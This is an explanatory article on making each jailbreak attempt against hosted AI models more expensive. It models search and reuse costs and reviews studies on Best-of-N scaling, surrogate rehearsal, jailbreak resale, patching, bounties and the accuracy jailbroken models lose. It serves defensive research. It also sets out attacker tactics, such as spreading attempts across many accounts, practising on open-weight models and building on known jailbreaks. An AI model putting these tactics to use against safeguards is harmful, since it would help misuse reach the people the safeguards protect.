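# Raising the cost of each attempt as a defence against attacks on AI models

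## What does it mean to make an attack on a model expensive?

Developers of AI models put most of their protective effort into stopping a model from giving harmful help at all. Another approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to try to make each attempt so slow, costly, risky or uninformative that most attackers give up and the rest need much longer. Security engineers have applied this reasoning to locks, passwords and ciphers for decades, but its use with language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, is recent.

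### Hosted models, safeguards and jailbreaks

Most people use leading models without having a copy of them. These are hosted models, which run on the developer's computers. Users send them text through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. Users normally need an account, often linked to a phone number or payment card. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can read, log, delay or refuse it, or close the account that sent it.

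Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour, and run it without the developer's monitoring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities and weak protections, found these models particularly hard to safeguard. According to its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, users can switch off any monitoring that came with it, and the developer cannot repair a weakness after release. The developer also cannot raise the cost of each attempt, because the model runs on machines the developer does not control. Open-weight models limit this defence for hosted models too, since an attacker has little reason to spend more on a jailbreak than on getting the same help elsewhere. They trail the leading closed models by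 less than a year, according to a 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that an international group of experts writes for governments.

Developers of hosted models rely largely on two safeguards. They train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and they run safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block whatever they score as harmful. When a safeguard marks an interaction as suspicious, it leaves a flag, a record that the user may never learn about. Classifiers miss some attacks and block some legitimate requests. Setting a classifier to block more will stop more attacks but also produce more false positives, which are legitimate users or requests that the safeguard treats as attacks, such as a toxicology student with a question about poisons.

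A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Under the definition in *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), the attacker turns a harmful request that the model would refuse into a different prompt, and the jailbreak succeeds if the answer serves the purpose of the original request, whatever the new prompt seemed to ask for. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. An attempt is any query or conversation in which someone tries to get past the safeguards or learn about them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. The budget matters a good deal because someone who can make a hundred attempts will soon get past a safeguard that blocks nine in ten.

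### Prevention, detection and price

A developer may want a defence to make attacks impossible, to catch the attacker, or to make attacks cost more than they are worth. All three aims are older than AI. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out design principles for secure systems that textbooks still repeat. They call catching the attacker "compromise recording". Their example is a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will notice the damage.

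Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording break-ins would work on computers, because a clever intruder could erase the traces. That objection mostly doesn't apply to hosted models, because users can't reach the logs. But detection has another weakness here. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a tactical plan, which its owners can replace once they know it has leaked, whereas a developer can't take back a dangerous explanation that a model has already given. Detection still helps, largely by making the attacker's next attempt more expensive, because the developer can ban the account, repair the hole or call the police.

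*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a 2025 briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that because nobody can remove every vulnerability, defenders should make attacks "so difficult, expensive, or risky" that adversaries either stay away or fail. A somewhat similar idea appears in the standard that the AI developer Anthropic activated in May 2025, with its model Claude Opus 4, for models that might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard concerns sustained effort, since it requires measures that make the company robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" those capabilities.

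### Why prevention leaks

Preventing attacks would be much better than making them expensive, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) gives strong reasons to think that prevention does not work. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods fitted to each. Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in an e-mail or web page that the model will read. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Such figures usually come from tests that use a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks that have little computing power and do not adjust to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks after seeing each result, and broke most of the 12 defences with success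 rates above 90%.

Earlier tests had greatly underestimated how often attacks could succeed. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the text given to the model, standard attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to withstand attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also got past three of four stand-alone filters more than 90% of the time, and past the most resistant, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful inputs looked harmless, so the filters could not have caught them without many more false positives. In a competition with over 500 participants, people collectively broke every scenario in a selection where automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

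Stacking several defences gives less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because the layers tend not to fail independently. ARI notes that if five layers each block 90% of attacks and do fail independently, the chance of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But filters are neural networks with the same kinds of weakness as the models they protect, and Nasr and colleagues found that adding more of them did not solve the problem. They still recommend filters as a useful but limited component that stops unsophisticated attackers.

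These results don't measure how much each break cost. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and state that they did not set out to study how hard any particular defence is to break. Their figures don't distinguish a defence that falls in an hour from one that falls in a month. Their automated attacks on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a hosted service need not reveal, although the human competitors managed with limited feedback. The team rightly warns against calling a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can overcome it in 24 hours, but a day on a cluster is still a real expense to an attacker who would otherwise have paid nothing.

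Safeguards on deployed products also fail to stop some attacks. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* said that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described a high success rate, even as developers combined more layers of protection. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). If even a developer willing to hold back products over weak safeguards can't prevent every attack, the remaining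 option is to make attacks more expensive.

### What attackers pay with

Money is the easiest measure to compare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that a reliable jailbreak costs from under $300 to more than $14,000 across four leading models. Attacks can also require a lot of computing power. One early automated method, which Nasr and colleagues cite as an example of how slow such attacks can be, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to tune a short piece of text. AISI prefers to measure expert time. Its testers needed ten minutes to break one system and over seven hours to break another released six months later.

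Attackers also use up accounts, because developers ban them. Someone who loses an account every few attempts needs a supply of new ones, with whatever phone numbers, cards or identity papers the developer requires. ARI describes the same burden in benefit fraud, where a criminal who wants to cheat an unemployment insurance system at scale has to buy fake identities and forge pay stubs, and may spend more than the fraud brings in. Finally, attackers risk exposure. In ARI's example, a burglar can easily break one window, but one who keeps doing it runs into cameras, alarms and eventually the police. ARI adds that layers of filters make an attack on a model harder and more expensive without making punishment more likely.

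These costs can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A student may have free time but no money, while a well-resourced attacker, meaning a state, company or organised group with skilled staff, money, many accounts and time, may hardly notice a bill that would stop the student. The cost also changes after the first success. The search cost is what an attacker spends to find a working attack, and the reuse cost is what each further use of it takes. With a universal jailbreak, the search may take days, while reuse takes almost no time or money for the finder or anyone the finder shares it with.

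### The work factor

In classical security, the work factor is the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. Saltzer and Schroeder took the idea from the protection of physical things such as safes, and advised designers to compare the effort of getting round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities. A person who types one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without stopping to try them all, so the password might do for a system that people reach only by keyboard. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on how much effort each guess takes and on who is guessing.

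The work factor also depends on what a wrong guess reveals. Suppose the terminal reported which of the four letters were correct. An intruder could then try AAAA, BBBB and so on, and would have the password within 26 guesses. The feedback signal is the information in a response about how close an attempt came, and a detailed one can make the work factor thousands of times smaller.

Saltzer and Schroeder nonetheless wrote that the work factor principle applies "only imperfectly" to computer systems. Many protection mechanisms have no keys to try one by one, and defeating them by systematic attack may be logically impossible. Attackers defeat them by finding a mistake in how they were built or waiting for the hardware to fail, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Smith (2012), reviewing the 1975 principles, reports that most analysts have since accepted the work factor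 after gaining experience with more kinds of weakness. He cautions, however, that figures for different kinds of weakness often can't be compared. For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, but they take very different kinds of effort.

Jailbreaking falls between guessing a password and finding a hidden mistake. Any text could be the prompt that works, so there is no fixed number of possibilities, such as 456,976, to calculate from. But attackers mostly search by making attempts, and the provider of a hosted model can count and price those attempts. Testers therefore estimate the work factor by having skilled people or programs attack a model and recording what it takes. A result of seven hours shows that people of that skill need *at most* seven hours to break the model. It doesn't rule out a quicker method, and the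 estimate may fall sharply once somebody publishes one.

Making attacks more expensive can help a developer even when the cost can only be estimated roughly. It does not require anyone to foresee every attack, and the operator of a hosted model can change limits, bans and the wording of refusals without retraining the model. Delaying attackers is also useful. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious people being able to use it cheaply, in which governments and others can prepare. Raising the cost may not prevent the gravest harms, where one success may be enough and an attacker may be willing to pay almost anything.

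### Three ways to raise the price

An uninformative refusal is a refusal worded and timed to give an attacker as little feedback as possible. Xu and colleagues observe that exposed scores and similar diagnostics make an attacker's search efficient. Uninformative refusals are meant to bring the search closer to blind guessing.

An attacker may escalate gradually, through a series of requests that are each mild alone but move towards a harmful one. To detect this, developers look for the pattern across a whole conversation or use batch-level monitoring, which searches many interactions or accounts together for signs that no single message would show.

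Friction is any delay, puzzle, limit, fee or identity check between a user and an answer. One example is proof of work, a puzzle that takes the user's computer a little effort to solve. A small burden like this hardly affects someone who asks ten questions a day, but it adds up for someone who needs ten thousand attempts.

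## How does the price of one attempt become the price of an attack?

The total burden on an attacker depends on the burden of each attempt and how many attempts the attack needs. In the simplest case, every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and a failure changes nothing about the next one. Let c be the cost of one attempt, including everything the attacker gives up for it, such as the query fee, a few minutes of work and the risk of losing an account.

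### Search cost and reuse cost

Let E be the expected number of attempts needed for one to work. The attacker always makes a first attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, in which case the attacker should expect to need E more. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. Since each attempt costs c, the expected search cost is c/p.

The search is only part of the bill. Before the first attempt the attacker may have to pay a set-up cost F, for accounts, software or training. Once a jailbreak works, each use of it takes a reuse cost u. Suppose the attacker, together with anyone who receives the jailbreak from the attacker, gets k uses out of it before it stops working. The average cost of each use is then

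(F + c/p)/k + u

In an invented example, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (p = 1/1,000) and each attempt costs c = $0.05. Ignoring set-up and reuse costs, the search costs $0.05 × 1,000 = $50 on average. If the developer raises the cost of each attempt tenfold, the search costs $500, which would put off many people who want the answer to one question. But if the successful attack is used 500 times, the search costs only $1 per use.

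The number of attempts an attacker needs can be far from the average. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the example, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, exactly the average, succeeds only 63% of the time, and one attacker in 20 still has no success after 3,000. A price that stops nearly every individual attacker may not stop a large group, because some attackers succeed early. Someone who gives up after 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of success, so out of 1,000 such attackers about 95 would find a jailbreak, and only one of them has to publish it for others to use it.

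Each kind of defence changes a different part of the formula:

| Symbol | Meaning | Defences that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Safety training and safeguard classifiers lower it. Uninformative refusals keep it from rising. |
| c | Cost of one attempt | Delays, puzzles, fees and limits raise it. So do bans, through the price of replacement accounts. |
| F | Set-up cost before the first attempt | Identity checks and restricted access raise it. |
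| k | Number of uses before the jailbreak stops working | Patches, bans and batch-level monitoring lower it. |
| u | Cost of each use after the search | Friction raises it, because each use is also a query. So does anything that makes the jailbreak unreliable. |

Halving p raises the search cost as much as doubling c. A set-up cost has less effect than an equal charge on every attempt, because the attacker pays it only once. In the example, an identity check that costs $20 to get round adds $20 to the search cost, as does a charge of two cents per attempt. Reusing a successful attack spreads all of these costs over k uses. Cutting k from 500 to 5 raises the cost per use from $1 to $100, as would a further hundredfold increase in the cost of every attempt.

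### Requests differ in difficulty

In practice p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, varies between requests. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests to the leading models of the time. When asked once, in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests. With up to 100 attempts per request the figure was 41%, and with up to 10,000 it was 78%. If all the requests had been equally hard, an attack that breaks 41% of them within 100 attempts would have broken more than 99% within 1,000. But some were much harder than others, and 22% still failed after 10,000 attempts. The easy requests were very cheap to break. On GPT-4o, a run with 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

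Those models and percentages are obsolete, but researchers still argue about the shape of the curve. Hughes and colleagues described it with the formula −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts and a and b are constants fitted for each model. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks −log(ASR) by the same factor. For text, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

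In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a similar curve by letting p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, vary between requests. They assumed that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that the attacker has *not* yet broken is about A × N^(−α), where A is a constant and α is small when many requests are very hard.

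Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts at each request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which calculates 1 − (1 − p)^N from each request's observed success rate p and the number of attempts N, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed. In three of their tests, the attacker needed between 223 and 484 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of the requests.

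If a developer makes each attempt 100 times more expensive, an attacker whose budget used to pay for 10,000 attempts per request can pay for only 100. On the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attacker's success rate then falls from 78% of requests to 41%. This is a real reduction, but much smaller than the hundredfold price increase might suggest, and the easy requests remain cheap.

An average value of p is also a poor guide to the search cost. In another invented case, half of the requests have p = 1/10 and half have p = 1/10,000. The average p is about 1/20, which suggests 20 attempts per request. The true average is 5,005 attempts, nearly all of them spent on the harder half. Feng and colleagues found that common attacks often have an α below 1, which in their model makes the average number of attempts per request infinite. The share of requests an attacker can break within a stated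 budget is therefore a more useful measure than the average cost of an attack.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law, arguing that the exponent drifts as N grows, so the share of unbroken requests eventually shrinks faster than a power law predicts. If the same holds for large hosted models, a forecast from a small test would understate the risk from attackers with very large budgets. It is far from clear that it does, because Biroli tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments altered the models' internal representation of the text, which customers of a hosted model cannot do.

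### Attackers who learn

The formula c/p also applies only if the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Suppose each failure adds another 1/1,000 to the chance that the next attempt succeeds, making the chances 1/1,000, 2/1,000, 3/1,000 and so on. The attacker then needs only about 40 attempts on average, so at five cents each the search costs $2 instead of $50. Feedback from failures can therefore matter more than the price of each attempt, since even after a tenfold price increase this search costs $20, less than half of what an attacker who learns nothing pays at the old price.

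In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how an attacker's success rate grows with the computing power spent on the search. They attacked models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly used classification tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary e-mail, because an attack on these clearly succeeds if the model misclassifies something it previously classified correctly. One of their three attacks guessed at random, while the other two used the results of each step to choose the next.

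Success rose smoothly with computing power. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computing power spent, the fitted relationship has the form

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a

where a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. While ρ is small, it grows roughly as κ^a. Independent attempts with one shared p would give a = 1, since twice as many attempts give about twice the chance of success. A value above 1 means that extra effort brings increasing returns, as it does for an attacker who learns, and a value below 1 means diminishing returns. Larger models often had a somewhat smaller a, although not on every task.

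Howe and colleagues then had the defender also spend computing power, by training the models on successful attacks. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But each time the defender doubled the computing power spent on training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than twice as much computing power as before. In that sense, the attacker had the advantage at every model size they studied.

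The defender's position is better than this suggests, because the defender pays for the training once, whereas the attacker in these tests paid again for each input. The attacker's advantage also shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. But the training did not reliably protect any model against a version of the attack that differed enough from the training examples, so a defender may have to pay for training more than once. The two stronger attacks also used more information than customers of a hosted model usually get. The results are better evidence of how these costs scale than of what a particular attacker or defender would spend.

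Attackers also learn between one model and the next. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reported that over two years, every time developers improved their safeguards, the institute's testers devised more sophisticated attacks. Any measured p therefore depends on both the model and the attackers at the time, and it tends to rise as attackers improve.

### Attackers who do not wait

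Delaying each answer adds little to c when attempts are independent, because the attacker can make them in parallel. Feng and colleagues treat repeated sampling as a set of parallel attempts because none of them depends on the result of another. If the service takes a minute to answer, 1,000 attempts made one after another last almost 17 hours, but an attacker who divides them among 100 accounts finishes in ten minutes. The attacker's main expense is then whatever they paid for the accounts.

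An attacker who learns from each reply can't spread the work out as easily, because each attempt depends on the last reply. Delays should hurt this attacker more per attempt, but there are fewer attempts to delay. In the invented case above, 40 attempts with a minute's wait after each take 40 minutes.

### Rehearsal where attempts are free

An attacker can also avoid most of the developer's charges by practising on a surrogate, an open-weight model that stands in for the hosted one. Most of the cost of the search then counts towards the set-up cost F instead of c/p, and the developer's friction applies only to the last few attempts, on the hosted model.

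How well this works depends on how much of the practice carries over to the target model. Feng and colleagues tested an attack generator trained against an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Within 1,000 attempts per request, it broke 99% to 100% of the requests on a closely related Llama model. On GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted model from a different company, it broke 72% to 75%, depending on which program judged the answers. Random alterations of the request, which need no training, broke more on GPT-4.1-mini, at 89% to 93%.

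The trained generator was ahead only at the beginning. By one of the two judges' scores, the random method had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. Practising beforehand thus gave the attacker a head start worth fewer than 15 attempts, which is trivial if each attempt costs five cents. The head start is worth much more if every attempt risks an account that took time and money to set up, because the first few attempts then matter most. Expensive attempts therefore give attackers a stronger reason to practise elsewhere.

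A surrogate can also show which requests are worth trying. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each needed, and the rankings agreed well between most pairs of models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement). The number of attempts a given request needed still varied a lot between models. The rankings agreed less, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, for a model with an unusual kind of safety training, so a developer benefits somewhat from defending its models differently from other developers.

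Rehearsal is also limited because the open-weight model does not come with the hosted service's private safeguard classifiers. An attacker can practise getting past trained refusals on the open-weight model, but has to test attempts on the hosted service to find out what the classifiers block, and each of those attempts still carries the developer's price.

### Sharing, selling and reusing a jailbreak

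Many attackers don't have to search for an attack, because somebody else has already found one. According to Davies, AISI's testers broke one model in ten minutes with a public attack that they already knew. Ten minutes is closer to the time needed to reuse an attack than the time needed to find one, so it can't be compared directly with the seven hours that a later model took.

A market would have much the same effect as publication. Suppose a jailbreak costs $500 to find and its finder sells it to 100 people for $10 each. The finder takes in twice what the search cost, and each buyer pays a fiftieth of that cost. A tenfold increase in c would affect the buyers only to the extent that the seller could raise the price.

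Known jailbreaks also make new searches cheaper by reducing the number of attempts needed. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random alterations with an existing jailbreak, they needed 274 attempts per request instead of 6,000 to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The existing jailbreak alone had a success rate of 6.3%.

A prompt that has worked once does not always work again. Hughes and colleagues resent each of their successful prompts 100 times, and the text prompts worked only about 30% of the time at the normal randomness setting. If p is 0.3 for a reused prompt, the reuse cost u is c/0.3, or the cost of a little over three attempts. That is small compared with a search of 1,000 attempts, but it gives the developer two or three more chances to flag an attempt each time the attacker reuses the prompt.

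*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter test that counts a request as broken only if every attempt in a series succeeds. A prompt that works 30% of the time would pass a five-attempt test only 0.24% of the time. The test is too strict for an attacker who wants one answer and can keep asking. It better suits a long task in which any refusal may end the conversation or get the account banned.

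The best universal jailbreaks do not have this weakness. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran an automated attack against the company's own deployed safeguard classifiers. A single run produced 135 pieces of text that an attacker could attach to other requests, though only six brought the classifier's score below 0.7. But in a test with 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got 92% to 100% of them past the latest classifier, depending on the model. With a tool like this, u is barely more than the price of a query.

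### Patches and bounties

Developers can counter reuse by shortening the time a jailbreak works. If attackers use a jailbreak m times a day and it lasts T days, they use it k = m × T times in total. For the $500 search, at 50 uses a day, each use costs $1 if the jailbreak lasts ten days, $10 if the developer patches it within a day, and about $250 if the developer patches it within an hour. Faster patching raises the cost per use, as more expensive attempts do, but it doesn't burden users who ask ordinary questions unless the patch blocks those questions too.

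*Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether developers could make such repairs from only a few examples of a new jailbreak. The most successful method, retraining a safeguard classifier, substantially reduced the success of both the example jailbreaks and others not included in the training, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. The benchmark tested only the repair. Developers must first notice the jailbreak, and the paper lists real-time detection as a problem that needs more research.

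Zhu and colleagues collected 28 old jailbreaks, mostly from Anthropic's bug bounty programme and from expert testers, and found that most no longer got past the company's current classifiers. Some still worked, including one of the expert testers' attacks, which got through 84% of the time on two of three models. The result shows that a stock of jailbreaks becomes less useful over time, but it doesn't show how fast, and k depends on that speed.

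Because developers patch the jailbreaks they find, selling one widely also carries a risk. Each extra buyer spreads the cost over more uses but makes it more likely that the developer will find the jailbreak and patch it. Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it rarely may keep it working for a long time. Patching is therefore good at disrupting mass misuse but poor at stopping an attacker who needs the jailbreak only once.

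Companies use bounties to buy jailbreaks before criminals do. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets past its biological safeguards, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026). Its general bug bounty now goes up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The security company Gray Swan has put up $300,000 in competition prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

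A bounty doesn't change the cost of finding a jailbreak, but a finder who sells the jailbreak risks losing the reward. At $10 a copy, a seller would need 5,000 buyers to match a $50,000 bounty, and a jailbreak with 5,000 owners is unlikely to stay secret. The bounty also gets the developer the example it needs for a patch. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a reliable jailbreak are well below $50,000, so if they also hold for biology, the bounty could cover the cost of an honest search.

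Bounties have obvious gaps. OpenAI's biological bounty is private, and researchers have to apply and may not be selected, so a person who stumbles on a jailbreak can't count on the money. A dishonest finder can collect the bounty and also sell the jailbreak, at least until the developer patches it. A bounty also gives little incentive to an attacker who wants the harmful answer itself.

### Does a jailbroken model still give good answers?

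So far, success has meant that the model answers. Hughes and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete. If jailbreaks also make the model less competent, the attacker pays the same price for a worse answer.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure this loss. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and nobody wants to test them. So the team took questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics, and made models refuse them. They did this with standing instructions, with extra training, or by rewording sums so that they were about bombs and other harmful things. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of its normal accuracy that the model loses:

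tax = (B − J)/B

where B is the accuracy of the model before anyone made it refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak.

The team tried eight attacks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tax, or share of accuracy lost, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. On the middle-sized Llama model, the worst attack cut accuracy on school mathematics from about 94% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% on the reworded sums. The team compared these answers with answers to sums about unicorns and magic potions to check that strange wording alone did not cause the loss. An attack's success rate had no clear connection with how much it reduced accuracy, and larger Llama models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones.

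Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise a year later with stronger models, mostly using attacks that experienced people had made on real safeguards. They applied their 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost 2% under the automated attack that had done best against the classifiers.

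The two papers disagree about whether the tax is lower for more capable models, and differences between the attacks they tested probably explain much of the disagreement. Some of the most damaging attacks in the 2025 paper used a second model to rewrite everything around the question, and a stronger target is not necessarily better at handling a confusing context. Many of the 2026 attacks disguise the question in ways a capable model can undo. Zhu and colleagues found that models which recovered the original question more often also answered more accurately, and that Opus 4.5 could recover questions that Haiku 4.5 could not. The 2026 paper covers models from only one company, but it is the better guide to what a skilled attacker can get from a strong model.

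If the loss, or tax, is t, and the attacker can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, the cost of each use is multiplied by 1/(1 − t). A $1 use becomes $1.08 at a tax of 7.7%, $1.49 at 33.1% and $12.50 at 92%. For the strongest models, then, the tax adds very little. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on it when arguing that a model is safe to release.

Harder tasks may be an exception. In the 2026 tests, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Even Opus 4.6 at maximum effort fell from 97% to 73% on questions about planning the cloning of DNA. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent that could use tools and delegate parts of the work. The agent was a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine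 jailbreaks it lost 40% of that score on average, with losses from 1.7% to 75.6%.

The 40% could be too high or too low, because the agents often dropped their disguise partway through a task, when a real monitor could have stopped them, and a better attacker might have adapted the jailbreaks more skilfully. The factor of 1/(1 − t) is also least reliable for long tasks, because it applies only if the attacker notices mistakes. An expert may spot a wrong step in a laboratory procedure and ask again for a few cents, but a novice may discover it only after weeks of work, if at all.

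## How much does it cost to break today's models?

Researchers have measured the computing power, money, expert hours and failed attempts it takes to break a model. They mostly tested different models and disagreed about what counts as breaking one, so nobody can yet fill in every term of the cost formula for a single current model. But the measurements show that some leading models cost at least a hundred times as much to break as others.

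### Computing power

Two attackers who each make ten attempts can use very different amounts of computation, because one may send a ready-made prompt each time while the other runs a long calculation before every attempt. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares such attacks by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs when it runs a neural network. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens (pieces of words). A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 250 tokens therefore uses about 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs.

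In these tests, the attacker works through a list of harmful requests and gives up on any request that hasn't broken after a set number of attempts. For each limit on attempts, the team recorded the share of requests broken, which they call the risk, and the average FLOPs used per request, including the requests that never broke. The risk-compute curve plots risk against this average compute. The compute to 50% risk is the average compute at the smallest limit that lets the attacker break at least half of the requests.

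Suppose there are ten requests and each attempt takes 20 TFLOPs. The attacker tries each request once and succeeds on three, then tries the remaining seven again and succeeds on two more. The attacker has made 17 attempts and used 340 TFLOPs, so the compute to 50% risk is 34 TFLOPs per request. Each of the five successes took an average of 68 TFLOPs.

The team tested ten open-weight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 200 harmful requests and allowed up to ten attempts at each. They used three kinds of attack. A template attack puts the request into prewritten text that disguises it. In a refinement attack, another model rewrites the request after each failure. A gradient attack uses the target's own parameters to calculate which changes to the text would help most, so it works directly only on open-weight models.

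The clearest results come from Tulu 3, a family whose developers published the model as it stood after each stage of training. For the versions with 8 billion parameters, Ehghaghi and colleagues found the following compute to 50% risk, in TFLOPs:

| Stage of training | Gradient attack | Refinement attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training to follow instructions | 59 | 11 | 9 |
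| After training on example answers (SFT) | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| After training on preferences between answers (DPO) | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning (RLVR) | 504 | 72 | 26 |

On Tulu3-DPO, the gradient attack took almost 13 times as much computing power as the templates, but succeeded on only 52% of the requests within ten attempts, compared with 67% for the templates. A sensible attacker would use the templates, so the relevant figure for this model is 41 TFLOPs, however well it resists gradient attacks.

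The last two stages of training made the model easier to attack. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the SFT stage, 67% after DPO and 90% after the final stage, which produces the version developers normally release. In another family, Qwen2.5, larger size helped mainly against gradient attacks, which need more compute than templates. From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for gradient attacks but only 2.8-fold for templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model.

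The computing power needed for an attack also varied by type of harm within a single model. On a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training, template attacks needed about five times as much computing power to reach 50% risk on harassment and bullying as on cybercrime. The extra training had improved protection most against harassment, misinformation and general harm. The fivefold difference comes from one model with 4 billion parameters and one kind of attack, so it may not apply exactly elsewhere. It is still a good reason to distrust a single average, especially if the dangerous categories are the ones that take the least computing power to attack.

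The attacks cost too little for the price to deter any attacker. A full gradient run, with 200 requests and up to ten attempts at each, took three to ten hours on one graphics processor. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, that is three to ten cents per request, while the template and refinement attacks cost a cent or less. The ratios between attacks and between models are more informative, though they also depend on what is counted. For example, the count includes an automatic judge that reads every answer, and by the paper's formula a judge as large as the target uses several times as much computing power as the target does to write the answer. Having a person read the answers instead would save most of that.

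The limit of ten attempts is also low, since gradient attacks usually run for hundreds of steps. "Not reached" in the table means not reached within ten steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues leave for future work larger budgets, attacks adapted to a particular defence, and leading hosted models. For a hosted model, FLOPs would be a poor guide to what the attacker pays, because the company runs the model and charges by the token.

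### Money

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates the cost of breaking hosted models. The team attacked the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

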